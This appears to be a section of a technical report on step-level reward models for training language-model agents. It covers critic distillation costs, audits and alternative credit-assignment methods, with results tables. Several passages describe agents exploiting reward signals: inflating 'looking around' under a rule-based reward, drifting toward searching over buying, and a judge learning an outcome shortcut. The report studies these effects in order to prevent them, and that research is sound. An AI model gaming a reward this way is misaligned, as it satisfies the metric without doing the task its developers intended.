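| Labels on the frozen set change by more than the critic's ordinary inconsistency | Return to the old critic, or relabel the student's training data with the new one |
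| People reject steps that both models rate highly, clearly more often than before training | Stop using the scores, correct the critic's rules and relabel |
| The gap in the highest band exceeds 0.10 | Halve the weight of the step scores, label more high-scoring steps and retrain the student |
| Agreement falls by more than the margin of error, about equally in all bands | Label fresh trajectories, add them to the old data and retrain the student |
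| The student's average score rises while task success falls in two audits in a row | Stop the run |

Before buying more labels, the developer should rule out that the critic has changed or that people reject its labels. Retraining on labels from a changed critic would mix two definitions of a good step, and retraining on labels that people reject would reinforce the critic's mistake in the student. Lowering the weight is a quick response while waiting for new labels, and AgentEvolver's weight sweep suggests that it sacrifices little late in training, when large weights did more harm than good.

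After retraining the student, the developer should recalibrate it and test it on held-out trajectories, including some from the latest audit. If it does better on new trajectories but worse on old ones, the new data probably had too much weight in training.

After stopping a run, the developer should go back to the last checkpoint that passed an audit instead of improving the student and continuing from the latest checkpoint. Wolf and colleagues found that starting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early exploitation.

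## Deciding whether to distil at all

A student costs money before it scores any steps, and the developer has to keep auditing it for as long as it is in use. A developer who expects to score only a few thousand trajectories should therefore keep calling the critic. Developers can also get step scores in several ways that don't involve distilling a critic.

### The break-even point

Let $F$ be the fixed cost of the student, which covers the critic's labels for the training data and the training itself. Let $P_{\text{critic}}$ and $P_{\text{student}}$ be the prices of scoring one trajectory, and $a$ the share of trajectories that go to the critic for audits. The student pays for itself after

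$$N = \frac{F}{P_{\text{critic}} - P_{\text{student}} - a\,P_{\text{critic}}}$$

trajectories. Suppose the critic charges \$0.05 per trajectory and labels 6,000 of them, and training costs another \$100, so that $F$ is \$400. The student costs \$0.002 per trajectory, and auditing 5% of trajectories adds \$0.0025. Each trajectory then saves \$0.0455, and the break-even point is about 8,800 trajectories.

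For a run of 19,200 trajectories, like the one by Fan and colleagues, the critic would cost \$960 and the student \$486, including its fixed cost. A second run with the same student would cost \$86.

These prices are invented, and the formula is too optimistic if it omits engineering time and retraining. Spending \$1,000 of an engineer's time on the student raises the break-even point to about 30,800 trajectories, or 1.6 runs. If each retraining needs 2,000 fresh labels and another \$100 of computation, it costs \$200, which takes about 4,400 trajectories to recover. If drift forces retraining more often than that, the savings never cover the student's cost.

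The next table varies the critic's price and keeps everything else the same, including the 6,000 labels.

| Critic's price per trajectory | Fixed cost | Saving per trajectory | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$0.40 | \$2,500 | \$0.378 | 6,600 trajectories |
| \$0.05 | \$400 | \$0.0455 | 8,800 trajectories |
| \$0.01 | \$160 | \$0.0075 | 21,300 trajectories |
| \$0.001 | \$106 | None | Never |

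A very expensive critic barely lowers the break-even point, because using it to label the training data is expensive too. In this example, the break-even point cannot fall below about 6,300 trajectories, whatever the critic's price. If the critic is very cheap, there is no reason to distil it.

Published prices cover most of this range. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels agents' trajectories, cost about \$0.0006 per trajectory with one judge and \$0.001 with two. Fan and colleagues paid between \$0.011 and \$0.027 per item to have Claude Sonnet 5 find the first error in samples from four benchmarks, mostly short reasoning problems. For a software-engineering trajectory of 131,000 tokens, the input alone would cost about \$0.39 at \$3 per million tokens. The developer can measure the actual cost by having the critic label a hundred real trajectories.

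*DecomposeRL* (2026) measured the effect of replacing a large judge with small ones, though not for agents. It trains a model to check claims by asking questions about them. A 32-billion-parameter judge originally supplied the rewards, and eight judges with 400 million parameters each replaced it. Training the small judges took 24 GPU-hours and cut each run from 240 GPU-hours to 48, so a single run saves eight times the compute used to train them. Average accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8% on familiar data and by about a point on two unfamiliar benchmarks. These figures don't include audits, but the saving is large enough to cover many of them.

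### Speed, privacy and live guidance

Waiting for a slow critic leaves expensive hardware idle. In the same price comparison, the language-model judge took 7 to 10 seconds per item, while a specialised model took about 0.3 seconds. But better scheduling can reduce the wait without a new model. Wan and colleagues cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction by running the judge during the agents' attempts instead of waiting for each trajectory to end.

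Privacy is a reason to run the reward model on the developer's own hardware, but that model need not be distilled. If an outside critic labels the training data and the audits, the developer still has to send it some trajectories. A developer who cannot allow that needs an open-weight critic, which may be fast enough to use directly. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) ran a judge of about 120 billion parameters on a single extra GPU. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four without the judge, an increase of 33% in time and 66% in GPU-hours.

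The strongest reason to distil is to guide an agent while it is still working. An outcome-aware critic can't do this because the outcome isn't known yet, and even a critic that works without the outcome may be too slow. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a model supervising other agents took 0.3 seconds to decide whether to step in, and about 30 seconds when it also wrote out its reasoning and advice. At every step of a 50-step episode, those delays add up to 15 seconds and about 25 minutes. A student that answers with a single label token works at the faster speed.

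### Asking a ready-made decision model

Fan and colleagues' method, DM-PRM, replaces both the large critic and the student with Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that outputs probabilities for yes/no questions instead of text. After each episode, the software sends Jev the task and a log of every action and observation, with a last line stating whether the agent succeeded. For each step, it also sends a question about whether that step made progress towards completing the task, which includes a definition of progress. In ALFWorld, opening an unsearched place counts as progress, but returning to a searched one without a reason does not.

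If $p_k$ is the probability for step $k$, its credit is

$$c_k = \frac{p_k-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group of attempts. The software multiplies this credit by a weight and adds it to the ordinary advantage of that step alone. It does not sum the credits of later steps, so it avoids the double counting in AgentEvolver. The table gives success rates for a 1.5B policy, in percent.

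| Test | GRPO | GRPO with DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 66.3 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7 | 92.9 |
| WebShop, standard test | 59.1 | 72.2 |
| WebShop, goals never used in training | 69.2 | 77.0 |

Each ALFWorld result is a mean over three training runs. The last row matters because most goals in the standard WebShop test also occur in training, but it is based on one run per method.

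Scoring a whole ALFWorld run cost between \$18 and \$19, or about \$0.001 per trajectory, and took less than 2% of the training time. The runs finished 4 to 10 hours sooner than GRPO runs on the same games because the agents learned to complete tasks in fewer steps. A student that costs \$0.002 per trajectory would therefore never break even.

A control experiment suggests that the decision model's judgement was responsible for the gain. Fan and colleagues replaced that judgement with a rule that gave a score of 1 to any valid step that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. After 60 iterations, the agent trained with the rule solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Looking around satisfies the rule without helping to solve the task, so the agent did more of it. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are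 very large.

The method's main weakness is its dependence on a closed outside service. If the service is unavailable, the run waits and then stops, and if the provider withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the run. The evidence is also limited to one small policy in two simple text environments. The software cut each ALFWorld observation to 400 characters, and nobody has shown that a decision model can judge a software-engineering trajectory of 131,000 tokens.

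### How accurate scores taught an agent to browse

On WebShop, the first version of DM-PRM made the agent worse at finishing its task. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases deserve low scores. Its searches are often sensible and deserve high ones. These are the average scores for some kinds of action in the first iteration, before any training:

| Action | Average score |
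|---|---|
| Return to the search page | 0.47 |
| Search | 0.46 |
| Open a product | 0.25 |
| All steps | 0.20 |
| Select an option | 0.18 |
| Buy | 0.08 |

The formula compares each step with the average of all steps. If the standard deviation is 0.2, an average search gets a credit of +1.3 and an average purchase gets −0.6. Training therefore encourages searching and discourages buying, although the agent cannot succeed without buying something. In a pilot run, episodes with a purchase fell from 39 of 128 to 23 of 128 within three iterations.

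Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. A purchase that scores 0.15 is below the overall average, so the original formula gives it −0.25. It is above the average for purchases, so the new formula gives it +0.35. Within each group, the credits for each kind of action now add up to zero, so they can affect which product the agent buys but not how often it buys, which depends on the outcome reward alone. They also lowered the weight of the credits from 1 to 0.3, because the agent learned to buy late at the higher weight.

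The same problem could affect a distilled student, or the critic itself, because the harm came from comparing scores that were individually reasonable. A developer can easily check for it before the first update by averaging the scores for each kind of action. If the actions that complete a task score below the overall average, each action should be compared only with others of its kind. In ALFWorld, those actions scored above the average, and the original formula worked well.

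### Learning step rewards from ranked trajectories

Another approach uses no judge of any kind. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second language model alongside the policy. Their method, iStar, defines the reward for an action as

$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{q(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is the history before the action $a_t$, $q$ is the second model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before its latest update. The reward is positive if the second model considers the action more likely than the policy did.

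The second model learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation trains it to give the better attempt a higher total step reward, mostly by making that attempt's characteristic actions more likely. The software then standardises the step rewards within each group and adds them to the outcome advantage.

With a 7B policy, iStar raised success on WebShop from 77.4% to 86.5%. On VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with images, it raised success from 86.3% to 91.7%. Liu and colleagues also tested conversations in which each agent pursues a private goal. Scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, although they describe these gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points as improvements of 14% and 48%.

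Because the second model keeps learning from the current policy's attempts, its rewards are less likely to go out of date than those of a frozen student. But the loss depends only on each attempt's total reward, so the model has to learn from many pairs which steps made the difference. Like GRPO, it may never learn to penalise redundant searches that are equally common in successes and failures. When every attempt fails, it has no pairs to learn from. The developer also has to train the second model and keep it in memory, and for WebShop it was as large as the policy.

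### Reading credit from a trained policy

If a model has already gone through reinforcement learning, its probabilities may contain usable step scores. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* compares the trained model $\pi$ with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from which its training started. It calls the result the progress advantage:

$$A(h,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}$$

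The formula relies on training having raised the probability of actions that led to reward. If the reference model makes a certain search 10% of the time and the trained model makes it 40% of the time, the logarithm of the ratio is +1.39. If the trained model makes it only 2% of the time, the logarithm is −1.61. The formula gives the exact advantage, even in a random environment, when the trained model is optimal for a reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Real models only approximate such an optimum.

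The experiments used the scores to choose among eight complete attempts at each task. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, across four agent benchmarks.

| Choice of attempt | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Best trained reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| One attempt without random sampling | 33.4 | 54.6 |

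Nearly all of the average gain over a single attempt without random sampling came from two of the four benchmarks, WebShop and a test of airline customer service. On the other two, the single attempt did as well or better and needed an eighth of the computation.

The scores can also predict whether an attempt succeeded. On 50 airline tasks, they predicted success better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for three of four agents. On 114 retail tasks, Sonnet was better for three of the four, mostly by a wide margin. The best way to combine token scores varied by task, and the main results use the best choice for each. One fixed choice still beat the other automatic methods.

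The developer needs both the trained model and the reference model, with access to their token probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. The reference also has to be the model that training started from. In a controlled test on a box-pushing puzzle, choosing attempts by scores computed with the true starting model found a successful attempt whenever there was one. With a related base model as the reference, the scores improved on random choice by only 4.1 points. None of the experiments used progress advantage to train a policy, and rewarding a policy for what its own training already made more likely could just reinforce its habits. For now, the method is a good baseline for any student that will guide a running agent, because it takes no training.

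### A step judge trained on outcomes alone

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a small judge without step labels, using a method called TIPS. (This is not the group behind DM-PRM.) The judge reads a finished trajectory without seeing its outcome, writes out its reasoning, labels every step and then predicts whether the attempt succeeded. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels earn no direct reward, but a judge that checks the steps carefully should predict the outcome correctly more often.

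This works well in mathematics, where a 4B model's F1 score for finding the first error rose from 60.3 to 85.2 with 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions. The gains for agents were much smaller. On AgentProcessBench, the same 4B model's first-error accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, and two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points. All three stayed well below the large models tested earlier.

The researchers explain the difference with a lower bound. Let $Z$ be the written reasoning, $Y$ the correct step labels, $D$ the outcome, and $R$ what the judge represents before it starts to reason. If the judge mispredicts the outcome with probability $e$, then

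$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - H_b(e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the steps. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the judge knew every step label. Suppose the initial uncertainty is 1 bit and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which makes the second term 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, as they nearly do in mathematics, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If 0.6 bits of uncertainty would remain after the labels were known, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

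Agent tasks often resemble the second case. The third Tokarev search is redundant, but a judge can predict the outcome correctly without identifying the redundancy, so TIPS provides little incentive to label that search BAD. The judge can also learn a shortcut. In mathematics, one 7B model kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined.

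TIPS also needs written reasoning at inference. In mathematics, a version that gave only labels improved by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the same model with reasoning. The reasoning took about 1,800 tokens per solution. The method is most promising for tasks where a wrong step usually causes failure and the developer has reliable outcomes but no strong critic.

### Measuring a chosen segment

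PROVER, the method of Jung and colleagues described earlier, has a language model pick a segment and uses new attempts to measure that segment's effect. It raised average success on three tasks from 54.1% with GRPO to 59.4% for the 2B policy, and from 60.1% to 64.4% for the 4B policy. GRPO with the same number of extra attempts reached 53.6% and 59.8%, so more data alone does not explain the gain. However, the reported variation comes from repeated evaluations and does not show how much the results would differ between training runs.

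For the 4B policy, the paid language model cost 4 to 11 cents per training step, or \$4 to \$11 for a 100-step run. The policy wrote 2% to 17% more tokens. A training step took 10% longer on ALFWorld but 62% longer on search questions. A local 9B model could replace the paid one on ALFWorld and search questions, but on WebShop the resulting policy did slightly worse than GRPO.

Because PROVER keeps only positive measurements, noise gives useless segments some credit, a bias that Jung and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example of a segment with no effect, the average bonus is about 0.10. For comparison, a success in a group of eight with two successes has an ordinary advantage of 0.75 in their version of GRPO.

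The method also skips groups in which every attempt failed, so unlike DM-PRM or a critic, it does not help at the start of a very hard task.

### Which conditions favour each choice

No study compares all these methods under the same conditions, and scores from different papers can't be compared directly. GiGPO, which compares attempts that pass through the same state, solved 66.1% of WebShop tasks with a 1.5B policy in Fan and colleagues' experiments and 72.7% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. That gap is as large as many of the improvements above. A developer should therefore choose a method based on what the task allows, then test it against training on the outcome reward alone.

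| Choice | Conditions that favour it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the critic | Few or short trajectories; a low price; rules that still change often | Live guidance with hindsight; possibly speed |
| Distil a student | Many long trajectories; only a large critic judges well; live guidance or scoring on small hardware | Some of the critic's accuracy; needs audits and retraining |
| DM-PRM | Short text logs; steps that a general model can judge; an outside service is acceptable | Control over the scoring model |
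| iStar | Groups with better and worse attempts; memory for a second model; no suitable judge | A strong model's judgement; a signal when every attempt fails |
| Progress advantage | Choosing among attempts; access to a trained model, its starting model and their probabilities | Evidence that it works as a training reward |
| TIPS | Reliable outcomes; wrong steps that usually cause failure; time for written reasoning | Credit for steps that barely affect the outcome |
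| PROVER | An environment that restores exactly; affordable new attempts; some successes in each group | Labels for most steps; help when every attempt fails |
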